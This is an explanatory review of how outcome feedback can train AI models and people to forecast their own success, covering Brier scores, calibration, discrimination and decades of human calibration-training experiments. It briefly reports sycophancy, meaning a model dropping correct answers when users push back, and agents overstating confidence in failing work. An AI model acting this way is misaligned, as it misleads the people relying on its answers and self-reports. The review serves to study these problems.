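# Training AI systems to predict their own behaviour through outcome feedback

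## What calibration is and which kinds of feedback can train it

Self-prediction is a forecast that a person or an AI model makes about its own future action, answer, success or failure. For example, a coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task over many steps by reading files, editing them and running commands. Before it starts on a bug, it might give a 90% chance that it will finish the fix. Later the project's tests run, and the fix passes or fails. The developers then train the model on that result, scoring the 90% forecast well if the fix passed and badly if it failed, and they repeat this over many tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes a system of this kind for agents in text-based games and a simulated online shop. The agent attaches a confidence from 0 to 100 to every action, and training later scores each number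 against whether the whole task succeeded.

Outcome feedback means telling a forecaster, after a prediction, what actually happened. Psychologists have used feedback to train people's probability judgments since at least the 1950s, and much of the vocabulary for judging forecasts comes from them and from meteorologists. For AI, the questions are whether training can teach a model to forecast its own actions and failures, and whether those forecasts would be dependable enough for a person overseeing the model's work to act on. A model's forecasts could improve considerably and still miss the failures that an overseer most needs to catch.

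### What a model can forecast about itself

Researchers have asked models to forecast four different things, and each needs its own kind of record to check against.

The most familiar target is whether an answer is right. A model answers a factual or mathematics question and states the probability that its answer is correct, as in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). The answer is then checked against an answer key. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) distinguishes in-advance confidence, which a model states before attempting a task, from after-the-fact confidence, which it states with its own answer in view. Stating after-the-fact confidence is closer to assessing one's own work than to forecasting, though the model still does not know whether its answer is correct.

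A model can also forecast what it will output for a given prompt, whether or not that output is correct. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ask a model about a property of its output to a hypothetical prompt, such as whether it would continue a number sequence with an even or odd number, what the second character of its reply would be, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then run the original prompt in a separate conversation and compare the output with the forecast. They ask about a property rather than the output itself because a model asked for the output could ignore the hypothetical and simply answer the prompt. If a model continues 80% of sequences with an even number, it can forecast "even" every time and be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the particular sequence. Binder and colleagues therefore compare every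 result with the score from always guessing the most common answer.

The opening case concerns predicting success on a long task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) contrast recalling a fact, such as the capital of France, with fixing a bug through a series of file edits, shell commands and test runs. In their illustration, an engineer asks for the chance of success at several points. Agents built on the same underlying model estimate it at 72% before any work, 78% partway through and 92% once the patch is complete, but the patch fails. These estimates would have informed, respectively, whether to start, whether to stop a run that is going wrong, and whether to accept the finished work without human review. Hathidara scores confidence against the final result, even when the agent states it in the middle of a task, because a long task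 usually allows many valid routes and often has no single correct next step.

The last target is how often a model behaves in some way across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, use sycophancy, the habit of giving in to the user, as one of their examples. They measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each academic subject, and ask the model to predict those rates. A single event can't show whether a predicted rate is right, so the researchers have to run the model repeatedly in each situation. They then check whether the predicted rates are too high or too low, and whether they rise and fall with the measured ones. Accurate forecasts of this kind would help developers, because tests cover only a small fraction of the settings that a deployed model may meet, and long interactions involving tools or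 several parties are expensive to stage.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. By the standard test, which Kelly and Mandel give in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, 80% of the judgments to which a person assigns 80% should turn out true. If fewer do, the person is overconfident, and if more do, underconfident. Underconfidence is also a problem, because an estimate with more doubt than the evidence warrants gives a decision-maker less information than it could.

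Discrimination, which is easy to confuse with calibration, is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that turn out positive than to cases that do not. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) repeats a hypothetical case that shows the difference. A doctor forecasts the sex of each newborn and gives a 50% chance of a boy every time. The doctor is perfectly calibrated, because about half of newborns are boys, but the forecasts are useless for telling which newborns will be boys. A second doctor who is far too sure of each forecast, but tends to give a higher chance of a boy when the child is a boy, would have poor calibration and some discrimination.

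The most common score for probability forecasts comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a system that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. The Brier score, in its modern form, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier's original formula added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern scale.)

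Suppose the coding agent states 0.9 before each of ten tasks and completes six of them. Every success costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and every failure costs (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is

(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33.

With a forecast of 0.6 each time, every success would cost 0.16 and every failure 0.36, and the average would be

(6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24.

The lower forecast wins because it matches the frequency. This holds in general. If the true chance of success is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected Brier score is

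*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A scoring rule is called proper if honesty gives the best expected score. Many natural-looking rules are not proper, including the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 from stating 0.6 but only 0.40 from stating 1, so training on it would reward exaggeration.

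Researchers often measure calibration alone with the expected calibration error. They group forecasts by stated probability into bins, commonly ten, and average the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. For the agent that always states 0.9 and succeeds six times in ten, the error is 0.3.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains it to radiologists as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. In the paper's example, a reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-point scale of suspicion. Pairing every abnormal scan with every normal one gives 2,958 comparisons. A pair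 counts 1 if the abnormal scan has the higher rating, one half if the ratings tie and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the AUROC, which was 0.893. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and guessing gives 0.5.

The rule about ties matters when a forecaster always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. If the agent gives 0.6 to all ten tasks, it is perfectly calibrated over those tasks, but every pair of a success and a failure is a tie. Each tie counts one half, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

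Stone and Opel explain that the average Brier score combines calibration, discrimination and the variability of the event itself. Miscalibration, which raises the score, is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the success rate at that probability. Discrimination, which lowers the score, is the average squared gap between those success rates and the overall success rate. Variability is the overall success rate times one minus that rate. Four ways of forecasting the same ten tasks show how these parts combine.

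| Forecasts for ten tasks, six of which succeed | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Variability | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every task | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 for five tasks, of which four succeed; 0.4 for the rest, of which two succeed | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 for the same first five tasks; 0.9 for the rest | 0.145 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.345 | 0.71 |

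The forecasts in the bottom row have the worst Brier score of the four, but an overseer might still prefer them to a constant 0.6. If the overseer has time to check only five of the ten tasks, checking the five with the lower forecasts will find three of the four failures. With a constant forecast, the overseer has to choose at random and will find two on average. Overconfidence is also easier for an overseer to correct, because a long enough record of the agent's forecasts shows that its 1.0 should be read as 0.8 and its 0.9 as 0.4. No such correction helps when the agent gives every task the same number.

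### Outcome, performance and cognitive feedback

Suppose a programmer states, before each fix, the chance that it will pass the tests. She gives one fix 90%, and it fails. If that is all she learns, she has received outcome feedback. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sees one in ten of her 90% forecasts fail, so she cannot tell from this failure whether 90% was too high. Goodwin, Önkal-Atay and colleagues (2003), in *Feedback-labelling synergies in judgmental stock price forecasting*, point out that outcome feedback draws attention to the latest result, which always contains some noise. They add that it is inexpensive, immediate and easy to understand, and that old observations do not distort it when circumstances change.

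Some weeks later a colleague shows the programmer from her record that she gave 90% to forty fixes, of which twenty-four passed. This is performance feedback, a summary of how often her predictions at each stated probability came true. She now knows that the fixes she rated at 90% passed only about 60% of the time, but she still does not know which of her next fixes will fail. The summary also takes time to accumulate, and it can reflect habits that a forecaster has already changed. Someone also has to choose what to include, and Goodwin and colleagues note that one measure covers only one aspect of performance, while several may confuse the forecaster.

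Cognitive feedback concerns the cues, or pieces of information, that a forecaster might use. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992) divides it into three parts. Task information describes how cues relate to outcomes, for example that fixes that touch many files fail more often than fixes that touch one. Cognitive information describes how the forecaster has been using the cues, for example that the programmer's confidence follows the length of the bug report and hardly changes with the number of files. Functional validity information describes how well the two match, using measures such as the correlation between the programmer's forecasts and the results.

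Researchers label these kinds of feedback differently. Stone and Opel use "environmental feedback" for what Balzer and colleagues call "task information", and give the example of telling a doctor that a high fever is associated with pneumonia. Goodwin and colleagues call much the same thing "task properties feedback", and use "process feedback" for a model of the forecaster's own strategy. Kelly and Mandel count a total score as part of outcome feedback, though others might class it as a simple measure of performance. Because the labels vary, it helps to check what participants saw before comparing experiments.

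Cognitive feedback is the hardest kind to provide. An analyst must guess which cues the programmer uses before telling her how she weighs them, and the guess may be wrong. Task information requires regular patterns in past data, and people often rely on judgment where such patterns are missing. But task information can supply what a record of hits and misses leaves out. Stone and Opel reasoned that performance feedback should improve calibration but not discrimination, because it contains nothing about which events will occur, and that task information should improve discrimination but not calibration.

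### How outcomes reach a model

Developers have two main ways to turn outcomes into training for a model. One is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on selected examples. Each example pairs an input with a desired output, and training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numerical settings, to make that output more probable. Binder and colleagues used 30,000 examples made from the model's own behaviour. For each one, they ran the model on a prompt, recorded a property of the reply, and paired the hypothetical question about that prompt with the recorded property as the right answer. The model receives the correct forecast and learns to reproduce it, so it does not have to make a wrong forecast first and then learn of the error, as a person would.

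In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, receives a score for each, and is trained to favour outputs that score well. Hathidara's live agent, for example, attempts each task six times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The score, or reward, can include a term for the quality of a forecast. Damani and colleagues give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, then subtract the Brier score of its stated confidence. A correct answer at 0.9 confidence scores 0.99, a wrong answer at 0.9 scores −0.81, and a wrong answer at 0.1 scores −0.01.

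A model can't increase this reward by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence. That strategy avoids any penalty but always scores zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right, stated with confidence *p*, scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, so answers more likely to be right score higher. This depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer with an even chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would score about −0.19 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

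Both methods give the model the outcome of each case but no summary of its record. The human distinction between outcome and performance feedback still only partly applies, because training does some of the remembering and averaging that a person would have to do. One failure at 90% changes the weights only slightly, but if four in ten of the tasks at 90% fail, the many small changes together push the model towards a lower number. The programmer's colleague had to use a tally to show her roughly the same thing.

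The same weights produce a model's forecasts and its behaviour, so training that improves the forecasts may also change the behaviour, an effect called behavioural drift. A model trained on records of its past answers may no longer give those answers, and its forecasts may then describe how it used to behave.

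## People who are told how their forecasts turned out

Weather forecasters have unusually good conditions for learning to state probabilities. They forecast the same few kinds of event every day and soon see whether it rained and how warm it became. The US National Weather Service began issuing probabilities of rain to the public nationwide in 1965, so its forecasters also routinely had to put numbers on their uncertainty. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) examined the results of American programmes and concluded that forecasters could give reliable, or well-calibrated, probabilities for both rain and temperature.

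*Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports an earlier experiment with four forecasters at the Denver office, who averaged 26 years of experience. Each forecaster first gave a median for the day's high or low, a temperature they thought the actual reading was equally likely to be above or below. Two of them then gave a range around the median that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the actual temperature, and a wider range for 75%. The temperatures fell inside these ranges about as often as the forecasters had said. The ranges were also much narrower than ranges derived from past climate records, so the forecasters had not achieved good calibration by being vague.

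The other two forecasters stated probabilities for ranges of fixed width, 5°F and 9°F. Their probabilities were considerably too high on average. With only two people in each group, the difference may come from the individuals rather than the format. Still, these two were overconfident on a slightly different task despite their long experience of forecasts and outcomes.

Kelly and Mandel also name racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as groups that get prompt feedback and are very well calibrated. The bridge evidence comes from a study by Gideon Keren, described in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005). Keren asked players to estimate the chance that they would make their contract, the number of tricks they had undertaken to win. Expert players were extremely well calibrated, while less experienced players were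 overconfident. Keren attributed the difference to the experts' greater practice with regular outcomes. But experts also know more about the game, and people who judge their chances badly may stop playing. Experiments that control who receives feedback are a better way to measure its effect.

### Training with summaries of past judgments

In the first experiment of *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants completed 11 sessions of 200 judgments each. They answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. After every session they received feedback on their performance, including a measure of their overconfidence and a graph comparing their stated probabilities with their success rates.

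The participants' calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The participants in the longer training never learned which of their answers were correct, so they could not have improved by memorising facts. They could learn the direction and rough size of their bias from one summary, and later summaries would mostly repeat this information. About a third of the participants already seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

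*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared summaries with plain outcomes, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had not done. In each of four weekly sessions, participants predicted the winners of 55 college football games and stated how likely each prediction was to be right. Before each of the last three sessions, one group saw its previous predictions alongside the scores. Other groups each received one of three summaries. The first covered calibration, and the second covered resolution, also called discrimination. The third, called covariance feedback, separated overall overconfidence, the difference in confidence between right and wrong predictions, and the remaining scatter.

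Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced participants' tendency to give probabilities that were too high. In the group that saw only outcomes, average overconfidence also fell, but calibration and the average Brier score got worse. This can happen because overconfidence is averaged over all forecasts, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, a forecaster might be right about 80% of the games rated at 60% and 70% of an equal number rated at 90%. Average confidence and average success would both be 75%, even though each set of forecasts was off by 20 points. Benson and Önkal had no group without feedback, so the changes in the outcome group may have come from practice or from differences between one week's games and the next.

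### Outcomes alone

In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) compared people who received feedback with people who did not. Participants in the first experiment saw ten years of inflation figures for an unnamed country, forecast the next year's figure, and stated the chance that their forecast would be within 20% of the actual one. They repeated this for 20 countries. Of the 87 people in the analysis, 46 saw the actual figure beside their own after each of the first ten forecasts, and 41 did not. Nobody received feedback on the last ten. Those last ten forecasts help to separate learning from effort, because people who only try harder when they expect to see a result should do worse again once the results stop.

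Both groups' inflation forecasts were too high. Feedback cut the overestimate by almost half, and this improvement lasted after the feedback ended. But the average size of the errors did not change, because the forecasts of people who saw outcomes also varied more. Niu and Harvey suggest that inflation looked more volatile in the actual figures than participants had assumed, and that participants imitated this volatility in their later forecasts.

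Feedback affected confidence less than the word "reduces" in the title suggests. People who received no feedback became more confident in the second half without becoming more accurate. People who had seen outcomes did not become more confident, but they were still overconfident. The feedback seems mainly to have stopped overconfidence from growing as the task became familiar.

A second experiment varied how often people saw outcomes, from every forecast to every fifth one. Frequent feedback had no more effect than occasional feedback, similar to what Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had found with summaries. Niu and Harvey's explanation is that once people know about a bias in their judgment, hearing about it again has no further effect.

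In the first experiment by Sieck and Arkes, feedback on many more outcomes had no detectable effect on overconfidence. Their 114 students played lawyers predicting whether potential jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. The jurors were real respondents to a national survey, and each profile gave the person's age, political party, drinking, religious attendance and view of sex before marriage. All the students judged 120 jurors, and half the students were told each juror's real view. Everyone then judged 60 more jurors without feedback. Among students who had only the profiles to go on, average confidence in these last 60 judgements exceeded accuracy by 13 percentage points for those who had received feedback and by 15 points for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

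The outcomes did have some effect, though. Other students in the experiment could also look up the prediction of a statistical equation that used the same five facts. After the test, Sieck and Arkes asked these students how often they had been right when they agreed with the equation. The average estimate was 66% among those who had received outcomes and 77% among those who had not. Receiving outcomes had apparently lowered students' opinion of their overall record, but their confidence in each forecast about a juror had stayed much the same.

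### Getting people to act on a summary

Sieck and Arkes next tried calibration feedback on 148 paid participants, all of whom were also told the outcomes. Some of them saw bar charts of their average confidence next to their percentage of correct answers, and had to say whether they were over- or underconfident. On the later test, these participants were overconfident by about 6 points and the rest by 7 or 8, a difference that could again have been due to chance. The failure surprised Sieck and Arkes because Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training had worked with similar information, although that training was more extensive. They thought some participants might have dismissed the first set of jurors as unusually tricky, and others might have ignored the charts.

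Their third experiment made the summary harder to ignore. After judging 60 jurors, about half of the 75 students saw their chart and then had to enter, from memory, their average confidence, their percentage correct, and the direction and size of the adjustment they needed. They could look at the chart again, but they could not continue until every entry was right. On the final test, their overconfidence averaged 6 points, compared with 10 for students who had received no feedback.

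The feedback did more to persuade people to consult the statistical equation than to correct their confidence estimates. Average confidence was 74% in both groups, but the students who had studied their record were less overconfident because they were right more often, 68% of the time rather than 64%. Both groups could use the equation during the final test, and these students consulted it for 68% of jurors, compared with 48% for the other group. In a smaller check without the equation, the same feedback lowered average confidence only from 74.6% to 71.1%. Accuracy was about 58%, so participants were still about 13 points overconfident.

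Another way to strengthen feedback is to score each probability as soon as the outcome is known. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, introduced a family of "Practical" scoring rules for this purpose, designed to be intuitive to people practising right-or-wrong predictions. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested one of these rules in two experiments with 610 and 871 participants. People chose the more populous of two cities and stated their confidence. People in one group learned whether each answer was right and, after each block of questions, what percentage they had got right. Another group got the same feedback plus a Practical score for each answer and, after each block, information about their overall over- or underconfidence. Neither group's calibration improved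 relative to a control group.

*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, a smaller study by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, had a more encouraging result. In a football forecasting tournament, 153 business students made 52 forecasts over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. The researchers describe the study as exploratory, and they estimated the effect by matching participants with similar characteristics. Martin and Mandel's larger experiments are stronger evidence about short automated training, at least for questions like theirs. Martin and Mandel note that the methods that have reduced bias usually involve intensive sessions with an experienced facilitator.

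### How far the gains carry

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also gave their trained participants other probability tasks. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, then checked whether the effects of the earlier training lasted. They retested people from that training after three months to a year. The 500 questions covered populations, distances and the order of historical events. For comparison, they tested untrained people and a group they called experts, which consisted of themselves, two research assistants and four other psychologists who had studied probability judgment.

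| Group | Answers correct | Average confidence | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 untrained people | 68.4% | 74.1% | 0.0118 |
| 15 trained people | 66.7% | 64.8% | 0.0055 |
| 8 experts | 75.0% | 68.2% | 0.0100 |

The miscalibration scores are in squared units, and correspond to a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of about 7 percentage points for the trained group and 11 for the untrained group. Trained people said they were 100% sure of about one answer in ten and were right on 96% of those, while untrained people said so for more than one in five and were right on 85%. The experts knew that people tend to be overconfident, and all eight overcorrected and became underconfident.

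Lichtenstein and Fischhoff were cautious about their result. The trained group answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly both in its last round of training and on this test. If its members had only learned to lower their stated probabilities by an amount that suited questions of that difficulty, they would look well calibrated on this test but underconfident on an easier one. The groups may also have differed in ways other than training, because the trained group had volunteered to return and the comparison group had answered a job advertisement.

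Kelly and Mandel later found signs of such a general shift in professionals. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three- to four-hour commercial online course. The course includes six practice tests with outcome and performance feedback. Analysts also learn to start with very wide ranges and to think of reasons why an answer might be wrong. In another exercise, they choose between betting on their own 90% range and taking a bet with a known 90% chance of winning. Anyone who prefers the second bet should widen the range.

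On each occasion the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about city populations and gave 20 ranges that they were 90% confident contained a city's population. Before the course they were overconfident about the ranges, which were too narrow, but underconfident about the statements. After the course their ranges were better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident about the statements. The analysts' improvements on the two tasks were uncorrelated, which suggests that the course had not given them a general skill. Kelly and Mandel conclude that it had made them less confident in general, which improved their calibration on the ranges but worsened it on the statements. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice may account for part of either change.

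### Conditions under which feedback helped

The clearest improvements came where people started with a consistent bias in one direction. Niu and Harvey's participants tended to forecast inflation too high, and the analysts' ranges were too narrow. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004) tested appropriate feedback under favourable conditions. They asked people for ranges that would contain the true values of a time series with a given probability, gave them feedback, and asked for ranges for new series. The forecasts were overconfident at first and improved significantly. A person can correct a steady bias without understanding its cause, and a few outcomes or one summary may be enough to reveal it.

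Feedback also seems to work better when the questions are similar. Niu and Harvey reviewed earlier experiments and noticed that learning the outcomes tended to reduce biased confidence when all the questions concerned one subject, but tended to have no effect when the questions covered unrelated facts. In an experiment by Anders Winman and Peter Juslin, people judged which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden. They were overconfident at first. Those who were told whether each answer was right lost this bias by the fourth of six blocks of questions, while those who received no feedback kept it throughout. Learning that you overrate your knowledge of death rates helps you judge your confidence on the next question about death rates, but helps much less on a question about an unrelated subject.

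Calibration did not improve, however, in either Sieck and Arkes's experiment with jurors or Martin and Mandel's with cities, even though participants in both made a series of closely related judgments and learned each result immediately. Weather forecasters, by contrast, state probabilities as a regular part of their work over many years. They also get prompt, clear results, which people generally find easier to learn from than noisy, late or missing ones. None of the experiments tried to reproduce years of daily forecasting, so they can't show how much of the forecasters' calibration comes from feedback and how much from training, weather data or selection.

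### Correcting the level and telling cases apart

Lowering every probability by the same amount can remove overconfidence, but it doesn't improve discrimination because the forecasts stay in the same order. Several of these experiments measured both, and most found that feedback changed people's general level of confidence but not their ability to tell cases apart.

In their follow-up, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the questions into an easy half and a hard half before looking at anyone's answers. They assumed that it is easier to pick the larger of two cities when one is ten times the size of the other than when they are nearly equal. Participants got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then divided each person's rise in confidence, from hard questions to easy ones, by their rise in accuracy. A value of 1 would mean that confidence rose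 as much as accuracy. The untrained group averaged 0.37 and the trained group 0.30, a difference small enough to be chance. At 0.30, a person whose accuracy rose by 24 points would become only about 7 points more confident. The experts did better, at 0.60, but the best of them reached only 0.73.

Niu and Harvey found something similar with inflation. People were more overconfident about countries whose inflation was harder to forecast. Feedback lowered overconfidence by about the same amount for countries that were easy and hard to forecast, so people still didn't match their confidence to the difficulty. In Sieck and Arkes's third experiment, students were on average 5 points more confident when they were right about a juror than when they were wrong. Feedback reduced their overconfidence but did not widen this gap.

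The largest test of the distinction used simple perceptual decisions. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) ran two experiments with 518 adults, about half of whom received feedback on every trial. Feedback improved the calibration of people's confidence and reduced their bias towards one response. It had no effect on their ability to perceive the difference they were judging, even after seven days of training. It also had no effect on metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their correct decisions from their mistakes. Haddara and Rahnev conclude that, at least in perception, feedback lets people adjust their strategy for a task but does not directly strengthen the underlying ability.

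This may not hold generally. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), who also studied confidence in perceptual judgments, found that feedback on every trial did improve discrimination when the task was difficult. The improvement may depend on whether people can learn from the outcomes what their correct decisions have in common. In Stone and Opel's experiment, performance feedback reduced overconfidence, but improving discrimination required a different kind of feedback.

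## People learning from noisy, delayed or missing outcomes

Prompt, accurate results helped some of these forecasters, but outside the laboratory people make many judgments without ever getting such results. A doctor may send a patient home and not hear whether the diagnosis was right. A company may wait years to find out whether a factory was worth building. Even a quick result usually depends partly on chance, so a poor forecast can turn out to be more accurate than a good one.

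### When results depend partly on chance

Psychologists have studied the role of chance mainly through an experiment called multiple-cue probability learning. On each trial, a participant sees several cues that each predict a number imperfectly, estimates the number, and then sees the right answer. There are often a hundred or more trials. The experimenter decides in advance how much each cue counts and how much random variation to add, but doesn't tell the participant. Afterwards, the experimenter can compare the weight the participant gave each cue with its true weight.

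*Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 works. In an experiment by Todd and Hammond (1965), 72 students tried to predict the number on the back of each card from three cues: the size of a circle drawn on the card, the position of a line across the circle and the position of a pointer on its edge.

People can learn simple versions of this task from the answers alone. Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965) asked 57 people to make 200 predictions from three cues, with ideal weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The participants' weights came to about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. Their predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.73, and the best possible strategy would have reached 0.83. In another experiment by the same researchers, 29 nurses ranked three cues correctly within 20 trials. Halfway through, the most useful cue and the useless one swapped places,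 and the nurses did not get the new order right until the third block of 20 trials.

Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) divided 30 students into three groups. One group saw the right answer after every trial, one received information about how the task worked, and one received both. Holzworth reports that the students did not need the answers in order to improve, and that seeing them made performance worse. This is surprising because the students who received both had all the information that the task-information group had. With so few students in each group, the size of the harm is uncertain.

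*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 measured effects. Feedback improved performance on average, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it.

### Why people abandon a sound rule

Suppose a teacher predicts students' grades from past test scores and attendance, and correctly gives test scores twice as much weight. A student with high scores then falls ill and does badly. The teacher can't tell from this result whether her rule was wrong or the student was unlucky. If she responds by giving test scores less weight, she makes a sound rule worse. The next surprise may lead her to raise the weight again. Her rule could be right on average over the year, but she would still predict different grades for two students with the same scores and attendance, depending on which cases she had seen last.

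Feedback can also be ambiguous because it often mixes information about how the variables in a task are related with information about how well the person is doing (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1989). A bad result could mean that the teacher has misunderstood what drives grades, or that she understands it but is being held to a demanding standard.

People also look for patterns in chance events. If a light comes on at random in 70% of trials, predicting "on" every time is right 70% of the time. Predicting "on" in a random 70% of trials is right only 58% of the time, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Most participants in such experiments do not consistently use the better strategy. Peterson and Ulehla (1965) suspected that participants were expecting sequences, so they had 21 people generate the events themselves by throwing a die. This group predicted the likelier event more often than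 21 others who saw a prearranged series.

An experiment by Earle (1973) fits this explanation. Some participants had to reason slowly with pencil and paper, while others had to go on quick impressions. The slow reasoners did better when the cues determined the answer exactly, but worse when Earle added a small amount of random variation.

But chance can't be the whole explanation. Adelman (1981) compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback, which gives information about the cues and how a person uses them. When the task's subject matter gave no hint of how the cues worked, people did better with cognitive feedback even though the outcome was perfectly predictable. A person who learns that an estimate was 12 too high still doesn't know which of three cues to weigh differently. Todd and Hammond found that students gained more from comparing their use of the cues with the cues' real value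 than from seeing the right answers, and that adding the right answers to the comparison didn't help further.

### The lens model equation

The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed, treats a person as seeing a hidden quantity through a set of imperfect cues. Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published formulas for it in 1964, and Ledyard Tucker gave the equation its usual form in the same year. A researcher fits two statistical models to the same cases. One predicts the outcome from the cues, and the other predicts the person's judgments from the cues. The equation then breaks accuracy into parts:

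*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r*ₐ is accuracy, or achievement: the correlation between the person's judgments and the outcomes.
- *R*ₑ is predictability: the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- *R*ₛ is consistency, or cognitive control: the correlation between the person's judgments and the weighted sum of cues that best reproduces them.
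- *G* is knowledge: the correlation between the predictions of the two models. It is 1 when the person weighs the cues in the right proportions.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It is above zero if, for example, the person has noticed a useful cue that the researcher did not record.

Take someone who weighs the cues perfectly and has no other useful information, so that *G* is 1 and *C* is 0. If predictability is 0.8 and consistency is 0.7, accuracy is

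1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

This person already knows everything there is to learn about the cues. Applying that knowledge consistently would raise accuracy to 0.8, but further practice with these cues could not raise it above that. If the person also picked up on something outside the recorded cues, and *C* were 0.5, the second half of the equation would add 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.21, and accuracy would be 0.77.

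The equation suggests what each kind of cognitive feedback might do. Task information can raise knowledge by giving the correct weight for each cue. Cognitive information could raise consistency by showing a person how unevenly they apply their own weights, and could also raise knowledge if they have some idea what the weights should be. Functional validity information, such as *r*ₐ, is less specific. A person who hears that their accuracy is 0.56 knows there is room to improve, but not whether to change their weights or apply them more consistently.

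None of these can change predictability, but a person who learns that it is low has a reason to be less confident and to stop reacting to every miss. Reacting to misses makes people less consistent, which may be how outcome feedback caused harm in the 1973 experiment.

In the experiment with 57 people, consistency was about 0.90 and predictability 0.83, so perfect knowledge of the cues would have given an accuracy of only about 0.75. Participants reached 0.73, which means most of their shortfall from the ideal came from inconsistency.

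Hammond and Summers (1972) argued that people often perform poorly because they can't fully control how they apply what they know. Connolly and Miklausich (1973) reached a similar conclusion by adding errors to the correct answers they gave participants. As the errors grew, performance fell, mainly because people became less consistent.

Because *r*ₐ is a correlation, it measures whether judgments rise and fall with outcomes and is unaffected by their overall level. Someone whose estimates are always 10 too high has an *r*ₐ of 1. In this respect, *r*ₐ resembles discrimination more than calibration.

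### Which part of cognitive feedback works

*Effects of Cognitive Feedback on Performance* (Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor, 1989) reviewed experiments on these tasks and separated cognitive feedback into its three parts. Many experiments had given people several parts together, so any of them could have caused an improvement. The review concluded that task information appeared to be responsible. An early experiment by Newton (1965) is consistent with this conclusion. Participants predicted students' grades from four cues, and they became more accurate in the three conditions where they learned how strongly each cue was related to grades.

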